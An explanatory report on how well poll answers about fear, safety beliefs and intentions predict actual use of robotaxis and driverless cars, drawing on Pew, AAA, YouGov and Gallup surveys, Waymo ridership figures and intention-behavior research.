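# How well stated fear and safety beliefs predict the adoption of autonomous systems

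## What would it mean for a survey to predict adoption?

In February 2026, 71% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Yet the driverless-taxi company Waymo grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*).

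Both facts can be true. If each of those 500,000 rides had carried a different adult, about one American adult in 500 would have taken one that week, so most adults could still be nervous. It is harder to say what anyone should have forecast from the poll. That depends on what the pollster asked, what counts as adoption, and the kind of forecast, since a survey can be good for one kind and useless for another.

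### Robotaxis and driver assistance

A robotaxi is a car with no human driver that carries paying passengers, who book it through an app. Engineers usually place it on a scale from the standards body SAE, which runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself everywhere in all conditions). Many new cars have Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed at the same time, but the human remains the driver and has to watch the road. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from the US road-safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". A Level 4 system needs no human driver but works only within a limited service area. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, gives "local driverless taxi" as an example of Level 4.

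People often confuse driver assistance with driverless cars. NHTSA avoids the term "self-driving" for higher levels of automation, partly because people wrongly connect it with how they should behave in the cars they drive today. Someone who has sat in a friend's car while it steered itself on a highway might well tell a pollster that they have ridden in a self-driving car. Pew Research Center (2026) tries to prevent this by explaining in its question that a driverless car "drives itself without a driver", though some respondents probably miss the explanation.

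The difference also changes what it takes to become a user. Driver assistance comes with a car, which is a large purchase. A robotaxi ride costs only a fare, and a passenger who hates it never has to book another, so a mildly nervous person might try one out of curiosity. But people can try one only if a company runs the service where they live or travel.

### What polls ask and what people do

Polls about driverless cars ask about four things that are easy to lump together as "trust".

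Stated fear is a person's report that they are afraid of a system or uncomfortable using it. AAA, the American motorists' association, asks directly whether people would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Pew asks a milder question, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?", and a person who answers "not too comfortable" might not say they are afraid.

A safety belief is an answer about how likely a system is to cause harm. In *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov put all four kinds of question to one sample of US citizens. It asked which is "currently safer to ride in", a driverless car or a car with an average person at the wheel, and whether widespread use of driverless cars would raise or lower the number of people killed or injured in traffic. Someone can believe that a driverless car crashes less often and still fear riding in it, just as some nervous fliers know the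 accident statistics. A few questions are harder to classify. YouGov also asked how safe people would feel as a passenger, which seems closer to fear than to belief, despite the word "safe".

Stated intention is a person's answer to whether they would use or buy something. YouGov asked whether people would "personally want to ride in a driverless car" if they had the opportunity. A yes to this question is a weak commitment, because wanting to ride is weaker than planning to, and respondents who live far from any robotaxi can say yes without having to decide whether to ride in one.

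Support means favoring permission for the technology, such as "allowing driverless taxis to operate in your city or town", in YouGov's wording. People can support that without planning to ride, and a regular rider can want stricter rules. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* describes a national survey that asked about comfort in four situations. Two of them involved sharing the road with a driverless car, one while walking or cycling and the other while driving. People who never book a ride also encounter these situations, so the answers about them are probably more relevant to support than to ridership.

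Adoption means actual use, which is commonly measured in three ways. The easiest for surveys to capture is the share of people who have ever used a system, though the question's wording can still be ambiguous. Pew Research Center asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", which a respondent could take as a question about habit, but Pew reports a yes as having taken a ride. Regular use is a stricter measure. Waymo evidently has regular riders, since in June 2026 it launched an invitation-only membership, with a monthly fee, for those who "rely on us most" (Waymo, 2026, *Introducing Waymo Premier*). The third measure is the number of rides, which comes from company announcements and regulators' records instead of polls.

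The number of rides can grow even when the number of riders does not. Suppose 50 people each ride once in a year. The next year, ten of them ride once a week and the other 40 still ride once. The total rises from 50 rides to 560, about eleven times as many, with the same 50 riders. So a tenfold rise in rides does not mean that ten times as many people have overcome their fear, and the ride count alone does not show how much of the rise came from the same people riding more.

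### Four senses of "predict"

A forecaster may want to know which individuals will use a system. Testing whether a survey can predict this requires asking people how they feel now, waiting, and checking whether the unafraid are the ones who later ride. Pew asked about comfort and past rides in the same survey. Such data can show that the two go together, but the ride may have come first and changed how people felt.

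A company deciding how many cars to build cares more about what share of people will ride than about which people will. A survey could be wrong about every individual and still be useful to it, provided the errors cancel out.

A survey can also be used to forecast change over time, with use expected to rise as fear falls. Testing that forecast requires asking the same question over several years and comparing the answers with ridership in those years. A survey that distinguishes riders from non-riders very well in any one year may be useless for forecasting growth, because something other than fear may be driving it.

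Finally, a survey might indicate which cities or countries will adopt first. This depends on the decisions of companies and legislators as well as passengers, because people who are comfortable with robotaxis can't ride them in a city that has none.

### Discrimination and calibration

Forecasters distinguish between discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a survey answer separates later users from non-users. Calibration is how closely the share of people who say they would use something matches the share who do.

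An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Of 1,000 adults, 600 say they are afraid of driverless cars and 400 say they are not. A year later, 10 of the afraid and 40 of the unafraid have ridden in one.

| Survey answer | Adults | Rode within a year | Did not ride | Share who rode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | 600 | 10 | 590 | 1.7% |
| Not afraid | 400 | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |

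Fear discriminates well between riders and non-riders in this example. The unafraid make up 40% of the sample but 80% of the riders, so they rode at six times the rate of the afraid. Statisticians often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen user gave a more favorable answer than a randomly chosen non-user, counting a tie as half. A worthless question scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Here, 80% of riders are unafraid and about 62% of non-riders are afraid, so the rider gave the more favorable answer in about 50% of pairs (0.8 × 0.62). The two gave the same answer in about 43% of pairs. Adding half of that 43% to the 50% gives a score of 0.71, which is respectable for a single yes-or-no question.

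The same answers are a very poor forecast of the total, though. Treating "not afraid" as "will ride" would have predicted 400 riders, eight times the actual 50. It also does badly at predicting what each individual will do. It is right about 630 of the 1,000 people (the 40 unafraid who rode and the 590 afraid who did not), while predicting that nobody will ride is right about 950. When few people use something, a survey answer can identify a group that is more likely to use it, even if most people in that group do not.

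This is a little unfair to the survey, because a person may have no fear of robotaxis and also no use for one. Strictly, calibration is a test for questions about intention. Whoever treated a question about fear as a question about intention made the eightfold error.

Conversely, a survey can predict the total number of riders correctly without predicting who rides. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 say they will ride and 100 do, but only 10 of those riders had said they would. Then 10% of those who said yes rode, and so did 10% of those who said no (90 of 900), so a person's answer doesn't help predict whether they ride.

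Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair, at least while conditions hold steady, because a forecaster who knows last year's rates can apply them to this year's survey. If fear drops so that 500 people are afraid and 500 are not, rates of 1.7% and 10% give about 8 riders from the first group and 50 from the second. That makes 58 in all, compared with 50 the year before, so a ten-point fall in fear raises ridership by about a sixth. If all 1,000 people lost their fear, the 10% rate would give 100 riders, only twice the original number. This assumes that the newly unafraid behave like people who were never afraid, which is doubtful. In this example, less fear alone could not produce a tenfold rise in riders. The rates themselves would have to change, as they do when, for instance, a service gets cheaper or opens in more places.

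### How a supply limit hides attitudes

A supply limit is a cap on use set by the number of vehicles, the service area or the law, regardless of demand. In the simplest model, the number of people who ride is either the number who want to or the number the service can carry, whichever is smaller.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 adults want to try a robotaxi this year, but the cars can take only 50 of them. The next year fear eases, and 300 want to try one. The year after that, a bad crash makes the news, and the number drops to 100. Demand was three times as high in the best year as in the worst, but 50 people rode each year because the cars couldn't take more. Anyone who plotted fear against ridership would find a flat line and might wrongly conclude that attitudes have no effect on demand. If the company then doubles its fleet, ridership doubles to 100 even though attitudes haven't improved.

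Something like this queue exists. In September 2026, Waymo let riders in gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Waymo also sells its top riders a membership that includes priority in getting a car, which would be worth little if cars were never short. The company was running in 15 US cities that October (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026) and planned to grow its fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). If rides multiply over that period, the extra cars will be an obvious explanation to rule out before crediting a change in public feeling.

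The service area also complicates forecasts about individuals. If a quarter of each group among the table's 1,000 adults lives where robotaxis run, the area includes 150 afraid and 100 unafraid people, and all 50 riders come from these 250. Predicting that every unafraid person in the area will ride gives 100 riders, twice the actual number. The same rule applied to all 1,000 adults gave eight times the actual number, mostly because it counted unafraid people who live outside the service area.

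Suppose instead that 240 of the unafraid live in the service area but only 60 of the afraid do, perhaps because the company started in cities where people were already keen on new technology. If one in six people in the service area takes a ride, whether afraid or not, there are 40 riders among the unafraid and 10 among the afraid. These are the same numbers as in the table, even though fear had no influence on who rode. The survey answer still discriminates between riders and non-riders, but only because it is related to where people live. To detect this, a survey must also ask about access. YouGov asked whether driverless taxis were available in the respondent's city or town, but only "as far as you know".

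Supply does not always limit the number of rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state regulator data to show that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. The fleet may have grown faster than demand. But Waymo was also preparing to enter new territory and recovering from a pause in freeway service that may have left its cars badly spread out. Hubbard could not tell from the data which of these mattered most. If demand limited rides in California that quarter, attitudes could have affected the number of rides more there than in a city with a waiting list.

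## How well do stated intentions predict behavior in general?

Until recently hardly anyone could ride in a driverless car, so most of the evidence on how well surveys predict behavior comes from other activities, such as exercising, using condoms, going to cancer screenings and buying cars. Researchers in those fields have mostly asked about intentions, and they call the difference between what people say they will do and what they do the intention-behavior gap. Questions about intentions have the best chance of predicting behavior because they are about the behavior itself. Questions about fear should predict it less well, and the same research allows a rough estimate of how much less.

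### How large the gap is

The best-known estimate comes from *The Theory of Reasoned Action* (Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw, 1988), which pooled tests of a theory by the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen. The theory holds that people act on their intentions, which they form from their own attitude to the act and what they think others expect of them. Across 87 behaviors, the average correlation between intention and behavior was .53, where 0 means that stated intentions don't help predict who will act and 1 means that they predict it perfectly.

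Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behavior that goes along with intention, here 28%. The other 72% comes from other factors, including changed circumstances, habit, lack of opportunity and errors in measuring intention or behavior. Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, reports the same 28% for psychologist Paschal Sheeran's later, larger pool of 422 studies and 82,107 people.

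Suppose that half of a group say they will do something and half of the group do it. If the correlation between intention and behavior is .53, roughly three quarters of the people who said yes will act, and so will roughly a quarter of those who said no.

Newer estimates are lower. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) brought together six meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) in which researchers measured intention first and behavior later. The average correlation over 465 tests was .42, meaning that intention accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. The average ranged from .40 for health behaviors to .58 for driving behaviors. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of .41 for exercise across 92 studies.

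The average of .42 falls to .22 once researchers control for past behavior. Many people who intend to exercise next month also exercised last month, so part of the link between intention and behavior comes from people continuing what they already did. The lower figure may be the better guide for robotaxis, since most people polled have never ridden in one.

Correlations also tend to be low when few people do the thing being predicted. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 adults, the unafraid rode at six times the rate of the afraid, yet the correlation between the answer and riding is only .19. Even if all 50 riders had been unafraid, it would have reached only .28, because 350 of the 400 unafraid people would still not have ridden. So a low correlation for robotaxis would not prove that the survey question is a bad one, and comparing it with the .53 from studies of more common behavior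 would be unfair.

### Who fails to follow through

Sheeran also sorted people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Prestwich reports that in the median study, 47% of those who intended to act did not. Only about 7% of those who had no intention of acting did so. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, conclude that the gap is mainly due to people who intend to act but don't. On this evidence, people who say they won't do something are much more likely to follow through than people who say they will, which seems bad for any company whose product most people say they would avoid.

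*Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) reports that in many studies of purchases, most buyers had said they had no plans to buy. People without plans seldom buy, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the buyers.

The two findings are consistent. If 100 out of 1,000 people say yes and 900 say no, adoption rates of 53% and 7% produce 53 adopters from the first group and 63 from the second. More than half of the adopters had said no, even though 93% of the people who said no did not adopt. The same arithmetic applies to Pew's survey, in which 71% of adults said they would not be comfortable in a driverless car. If only one in 14 of them took a ride, those riders would make up 5% of all adults.

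Some people don't follow through on their intentions because they forget, miss the opportunity, or have second thoughts at the last moment. Others run into circumstances outside their control. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, gives the example of people who plan to buy a new car within six months and then lose their job, or find that the manufacturer has delayed the model they wanted. Conversely, someone who didn't plan to buy a car may have to because the old one broke down.

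A person's intention can also change before they have a chance to act on it. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intention correlated with behavior at .60 for people whose intentions were stable over time and .27 for people whose intentions were not. Experience with a behavior tends to make intentions more stable, until the behavior becomes so habitual that intention stops mattering much. Someone who has never seen a robotaxi has no such experience, and may make up an answer on the spot when asked if they would ride in one.

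Intentions should also predict behavior better when respondents have control over whether they act. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Behavioral Control Moderating Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, found that intentions predict health behavior better among people who feel in control of it, although the effect varied a lot between studies and other reviews have found mixed support. The weak results may be partly due to measuring *perceived* control, since people misjudge how hard things are. There is much less doubt that actual difficulty weakens the link between intention and behavior, and using a robotaxi is extremely difficult for someone whose city has none.

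### What happens when intentions change

A correlation between intention and behavior does not show how much behavior would change if intentions did. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) addresses this question by reviewing 47 experiments. In each, researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behavior with that of a control group.

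On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but did more of the behavior than only about 64%.

Even this may overstate the effect of intentions. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07 standard deviations), and behavior still rose by 0.20. If those experiments are a fair baseline, stronger intentions account for about 0.16 of the 0.36, and the rest would come from other effects of the treatments, such as making people more confident that they could carry out the behavior. It is uncertain whether the baseline is fair, because the treatments may have differed in other ways. However, the treatments that changed intentions most also tended to change behavior most.

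Conner and Norman summarize later collections of experiments, in which behavior rose along with intentions, but by varying amounts. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and activity by only 0.15. In 25 experiments on activity and diet, intentions rose by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41.

Attitudes are closer to fear than intentions are, and the evidence linking them to behavior is more encouraging. In 87 experiments that succeeded in changing people's attitudes, attitudes improved by an average of 0.47 standard deviations and behavior by 0.38. So changing how people feel about something can change what they do. A campaign that made people less afraid of driverless cars would probably lead some to ride who otherwise wouldn't have, provided they could get a car. But the average effect is modest, and the participants in these experiments could mostly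 exercise, eat better or get screened without waiting for a company to start service in their area.

### When intentions forecast sales

Companies often use intention surveys. Morwitz mentions a study in which 70% to 90% of market research clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions.

In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) examined what makes purchase-intention surveys more or less accurate. In the version published in 2007, intentions correlated more closely with purchases for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, and over short periods than over long ones. The correlation was also higher when people answered about a specific brand or model instead of a whole product category. Intentions predicted how many people would try a product better than they predicted its total sales.

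Nearly all of these comparisons suggest that most polls about driverless cars will be relatively poor predictors of behavior. The product is new, a ride lasts only minutes, and pollsters usually ask about driverless cars in general, without naming a service or a date. If trial is easier to forecast than total sales, a survey is more likely to predict how many people will ever try a robotaxi than how many rides they will take.

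Surveys of intentions can improve sales forecasts even when past sales data are available. Armstrong and colleagues compared forecasts from intentions with a simple extrapolation of past sales, using French and American data on car purchases and American data on subscriptions to wireless phone service. They corrected the intentions using the difference between what people had said and what they had bought in the previous period. With this correction, and with several methods averaged together, the forecasts from intentions had about a third less error than the extrapolation.

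Using intentions improved the forecasts for cars, but the gain was small in absolute terms because past sales already predicted purchases well. About 20% of the French sample bought a car in any given year. Extrapolating from past sales missed the number of buyers by about 3.3%, and using intentions reduced that error to 2.3%.

Wireless service is a closer parallel to robotaxis, since it was fairly new in the mid-1990s and subscriptions were growing fast. Intentions improved forecasts there too. The combined forecast had 59% of the error of a forecast that assumed no change when the survey questions covered the next six months, and 74% when they covered the next twelve. But unlike nearly all polls about driverless cars, these surveys sampled people who met the company's criteria for its target market, were repeated over four years, and included follow-up interviews to see who had subscribed.

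The only earlier comparison, by Lee, Elango and Schnaars in 1997, had found the opposite, that intentions were almost useless for forecasting sales of cars and houses. Armstrong and colleagues applied each study's method to the other's data, and the results for each data set stayed the same. They suspected the difference came from the earlier survey, which offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" and did not follow up the same households. That is plausible but still a guess. If it is right, ordinary opinion polls may also be poor predictors, since they too tend to use short scales and interview different people each time.

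The method corrects the answers using past sales, which new products don't have, so Armstrong and colleagues draw no conclusion about new products. They expect intentions to predict behavior best when the purchase is important, the respondent has a plan and is able to carry it out, and new information is unlikely to change it. A taxi ride fits these conditions poorly, because most people don't plan one months ahead, and a single report of a crash or a friend's enthusiastic account could change their minds.

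### How asking changes the answer

Almost all of this evidence is flawed because researchers have to ask people about their intentions, and the question itself can affect what people do next. Someone who has just told an interviewer that they will probably buy a new computer has thought about it more than they otherwise would have, and may be more likely to buy one.

Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005), in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, compared how closely intentions matched later purchases among surveyed consumers and similar consumers who had not been surveyed. They used the surveyed consumers' answers, together with other information available for everyone, to estimate what both groups had intended before the survey. Across three large field studies, the correlation between estimated intentions and purchases was on average 58% higher among the surveyed consumers.

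If that effect applied to the average correlation of .53, the correlation for people who had not been surveyed would be about .34 (.53 divided by 1.58), and intention would account for 11% of the variation in behavior instead of 28%. This conversion is rough, because the 58% comes from consumer purchases and the .53 from all kinds of behavior. The effect still matters for forecasting, because forecasters want to predict the behavior of the whole population, and almost no one in it has taken the survey.

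Asking people about their intentions probably inflates the link between intentions and behavior in the marketing results, but isn't the whole reason for it. Armstrong and colleagues checked their wireless forecasts against subscription data from other households and from a firm that tracked the whole market. Forecasts based on intentions were still more accurate than extrapolation.

### General attitudes and particular acts

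The surveys discussed so far asked about the behavior in question, but many polls about driverless cars ask about something broader. Under the compatibility principle that Ajzen and Fishbein described in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), an attitude predicts an act well only if the two match in action, target, context and time. A general attitude predicts a specific act poorly because many other things affect whether a person does it on a given occasion. It can better predict a broad pattern of behavior, in which the differences between occasions tend to cancel out.

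Davidson and Jaccard (1979) found that more specific questions about attitudes predicted behavior better. They asked women about birth control and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general barely correlated with using the pill (.08). The correlation was .32 for their attitude to birth control pills, .53 for their attitude to *using* the pill, and .57 for their attitude to using it during the next two years. That last question predicted use as well as most measures of intention do.

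Pew's question about how comfortable people would be riding in a driverless car specifies an action and a target but no place, company, price or date. AAA's question about being afraid to ride has the same gaps. YouGov's question about whether driverless cars would raise or lower traffic deaths matches the decision to ride even less closely, since it isn't about the respondent riding. A compatible question would be something like "How likely are you to take a Waymo in Phoenix in the next three months?", which would make sense only for people who expect to be in Phoenix.

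Pollsters have good reason to ask general questions, because they want to know what the public thinks of a technology and most people can't answer a question about booking a ride in Phoenix. But it is a mistake to read the results as a forecast of bookings.

### The technology acceptance model

Researchers who study new technology often rely on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). The model starts with a person's beliefs about how useful a system would be and how easy it would be to use. Davis defined usefulness as how much the system would improve the person's performance at work.

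In the early version of the model, a system's features and the person's experience with it shape the two beliefs. Ease of use also increases usefulness, since a system that takes less effort leaves more time for getting things done. Both beliefs shape the person's attitude to using the system, which shapes their intention to use it, and intention leads to use. Usefulness also affects intention directly, because people will use a tool they dislike if it helps them enough.

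The original model doesn't include fear, but researchers could add it as another influence on attitude or intention. In that version, a nervous person who finds robotaxis very useful might still intend to ride. The last step, from intention to use, is harder to study because surveys can measure everything up to intention in one sitting, whereas use takes time and access to the system. A study of driverless cars in a place where nobody can ride in one can measure intention but not use.

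One of the first tests, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989), measured use as well as intention. The researchers gave 107 business students a one-hour introduction to a word processor and asked whether they intended to use it. Their answers correlated at .35 with how much they used it 14 weeks later. When the students were asked again at the end of the 14 weeks, intention and use correlated at .63. Part of the increase arose because the students were by then describing a habit rather than predicting one. But the difference also suggests that people know little about their future use of a system after a brief introduction, and most people who answer polls about driverless cars have had less than that.

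In their 2010 review, *Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?*, Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues counted how many of 79 studies found a significant link between people's beliefs or intentions and their actual use of a technology. Intention was likely to correlate with use, while perceived usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. One can learn little from this count about how strong the links are, but the pattern is what one would expect if beliefs affected use mainly through intention, with the effect weakening at each step. It also means that a study showing that a belief strongly predicts the *intention* to use a driverless car has not shown that the belief predicts riding in one.

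### Why fear should predict less well than intention

Conner and Norman's averages can be used to estimate the size of that loss. The averages are for attitudes, meaning how favorably people evaluate doing something, so applying them to fear is an approximation that treats a lack of fear as a favorable attitude.

The average correlation between attitude and intention is .51, and between intention and behavior .42. If attitudes affected behavior only through intentions, the correlation between attitude and behavior would be .51 × .42, or about .21. The actual average is .30, so attitudes must also affect behavior in other ways. That correlation is still well below the .42 between intention and behavior.

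The table illustrates this for a group in which half the people give the more favorable answer and half go on to act.

| Survey answer | Correlation with behavior | Share of variation | Act after a favorable answer | Act after an unfavorable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | .42 | 18% | 71% | 29% |
| Attitude, actual average | .30 | 9% | 65% | 35% |
| Attitude, if it worked only through intention | .21 | 5% | 61% | 39% |

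Intention predicts behavior better than being unafraid does whenever its direct effect is larger, however closely the two are related. Let *b* be the effect of intention on behavior with fear held constant, *c* the effect of being unafraid with intention held constant, and *r* the correlation between being unafraid and intending to ride. Intention then has a correlation of *b* + *rc* with behavior, and being unafraid has a correlation of *c* + *rb*. The first exceeds the second by (*b* − *c*)(1 − *r*). The pooled averages imply that *b* is about .36 and *c* about .12, which gives the difference of .12 between the first two rows of the table.

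Both predictors are weaker for changes in behavior, which are closer to a first robotaxi ride. The averages are .22 for intention and .14 for attitude, and attitude adds almost no predictive power once researchers account for intention.

Fear might be an exception, since there is some reason to think it could have an unusually large direct effect on behavior. The National Cancer Institute points out that people who say they intend to have a mammogram or a colonoscopy may not consider how anxious they will be when the time comes. Sheeran and Webb describe a study in which people who were worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, despite strong intentions to go. A person could also plan to take a robotaxi and then be too afraid to get in when a car with an empty driver's seat pulls up. A survey question about fear might detect this where a question about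 intention would not.

Feelings also seem to predict behavior better than beliefs about consequences do. In one of the meta-analyses that Conner and Norman cite, behavior had a correlation of .30 with how pleasant or unpleasant people expected it to be, and .19 with how beneficial or harmful they thought it was. If the same pattern holds for driverless cars, asking people whether they would be afraid to ride should be a better way to predict who rides than asking them whether the cars are safe.

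## What do people say about the safety of driverless cars?

Most American drivers told AAA in 2016 that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and most still said so in 2025. Other pollsters also find more people against riding than in favor, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 69% of respondents were worried about driverless cars and 55% would not want to ride in one, but only 34% thought widespread use would lead to more road deaths and injuries.

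### How many people would be uncomfortable

The table below compares recent national surveys about riding in driverless cars. It includes Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) and a consumer poll by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, which CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* and Andrew Hawkins of *The Verge* covered.

| Survey | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
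|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb. 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults | "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" | 71% not too or not at all comfortable, 16% somewhat, 7% extremely or very |
| Batur and Pendyala (Transportation Heartbeat of America) | Feb.–March 2026 | 8,567 adults | How comfortable they would feel riding alone in an autonomous vehicle | 24.7% somewhat or very comfortable |
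| YouGov | May 1–5, 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | Whether they would "personally want to ride", given the opportunity | 55% no, 32% yes, 4% already had |
| Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report | March 23–29, 2026 | 2,081 US residents | Whether they would ride in a self-driving taxi | 53% never, 26% not considering it |
| Marist Poll | July 17–21, 2025 | 1,542 adults | How likely they would be to try a service "such as Waymo", if available | 56% not very likely or not likely at all |

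Pew found that 7% of people would be comfortable, compared with nearly 25% in Batur and Pendyala's survey, mostly because Pew's figure leaves out those who would be "somewhat comfortable". Adding them gives 23%, so two large surveys from about the same time agree to within two percentage points. Their figures for discomfort are harder to compare because Batur and Pendyala used a five-point scale, which probably had a neutral option in the middle. Some of the other 75% may therefore not be uncomfortable.

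Batur and Pendyala's respondents were about as comfortable riding alone in a driverless car as they were driving alongside one (24.5%) or walking or cycling near one (22.0%), even though a passenger has much less control than a driver in the next lane. Perhaps many people answer all three questions from one general feeling about the technology. If so, their answers may not help much in predicting who will book a ride, since general attitudes tend to predict specific acts poorly.

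Marist's question is closer to an actual decision. Marist named a company, asked only about trying the service, and told respondents to assume they could get a car. Up to 44% may have been likely to try one, nearly twice the share who told Pew they would be at least somewhat comfortable. The two polls were seven months apart and used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But people can expect to be uncomfortable and still want to try something once.

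The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report's figures look harsher, since 53% and 26% add up to 79%. However, people who live far from any robotaxi service might reasonably say they are "not considering it" even if they would accept a ride.

### Whether fear is falling

AAA has the longest-running series of surveys on fear of self-driving cars. Fortune (2017) reported that 78% of respondents were afraid to ride in one, which AAA described as unchanged from 2016. Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* reports that the share fell to 63% in late 2017, then rose to 73% in 2018 after several well-publicized crashes. Cars.com's *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* gives 71% for the 2019 survey. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives 55% for 2022, 68% for 2023 and 66% for 2024. InsideEVs reported 61% in 2025, from a sample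 of 888.

A sample of that size has a margin of error of at least three points, so the fall from 66% to 61% is barely larger than chance could produce. The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is much too large to be due to chance if the samples were of similar size.

The share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars fell from 78% to 61%, but trust also fell, and more drivers became unsure. Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reported that 19% of drivers would trust a self-driving car and 4% were unsure. By 2025, 13% would trust one and 26% were unsure.

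| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust | Afraid, as a share of those who were not unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% | 80% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

Fear and trust both fell between 2017 and 2025. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share who were afraid hardly changed. People may have become less certain, but the large rise in "unsure" answers could also come from a change in how AAA offered that option, such as showing it on a screen instead of waiting for respondents to volunteer it. A forecaster who used only the headline figure would conclude that resistance had dropped by about a fifth, which the rest of the data does not support.

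Some respondents may also have been thinking of cars with driver-assistance systems, which still need a driver. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that in AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without any supervision. People who believe that could easily count a crash involving driver assistance as evidence about driverless cars.

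The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined over those six years, while the share of drivers who told AAA they were afraid fell from 71% to 61%. The foundation analyzed answers only from licensed drivers aged 16 and over who had at least some familiarity with vehicle automation, and its questions were about cars that could drive themselves everywhere (Level 5). Either of these differences could explain why the results disagree, as could the growth in "unsure" answers to AAA.

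The foundation also found that people became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains. Drivers increasingly preferred Level 2 driver assistance too, which they came to see as safer and more trustworthy. So a growing dislike of automation in general doesn't explain why people became less comfortable with robotaxis. People may think less can go badly wrong with trains, which run on tracks, or with driver assistance, which leaves a human in charge. This is a guess, but malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation.

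James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup that roads would be safest if all or most cars were driverless fell from 28% in 2018 to 19% in October 2025. The share who thought all or mostly human-operated cars would be safest rose from 47% to 58%. Yet the share who said they would get a driverless car of their own if such cars became easy to obtain within two decades was 19% in both years.

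Confidence in the safety of driverless cars fell by nine points, but stated intentions to own one did not change. Perhaps the people who lost confidence had never planned to buy one. Or a question about owning one within 20 years may be too remote for a change in safety beliefs to affect the answer. Meanwhile, the share who expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years rose from 19% to 31%.

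### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters' results can differ because of their samples as well as their questions. YouGov's polls avoid this problem because the same people answered many questions. YouGov repeated most of the questions in March 2025, September 2025 and May 2026.

| Answer | March 2025 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried about the use of driverless cars | 70% | 75% | 69% |
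| Would feel unsafe as a passenger in one | 63% | 64% | 61% |
| Would not want to ride in one | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| A car driven by an average person is currently safer to ride in | 68% | 70% | 65% |
| A driverless car is currently safer to ride in | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Widespread use would increase deaths and injuries | 34% | 42% | 34% |
| Widespread use would decrease them | 18% | 16% | 21% |

Answers varied more between questions than between polls. Every poll had a margin of error of about four points, so a change of less than five or six points from one poll to the next could easily be chance. No answer differed by more than that between March 2025 and May 2026. In the interim, however, the share expecting more deaths and injuries rose from 34% to 42% and then fell back, which is harder to attribute to chance. An earlier YouGov poll with *The Economist* found that 76% were worried and 68%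 would feel unsafe as a passenger. Both figures are seven points higher than in May 2026, so concern may have slowly declined.

In May 2026, 61% of respondents said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, but only 34% expected widespread use to cause more deaths and injuries. So at least 27% would feel unsafe but didn't say that widespread use would hurt more people. Many of them were probably among the 29% who weren't sure how it would affect casualties.

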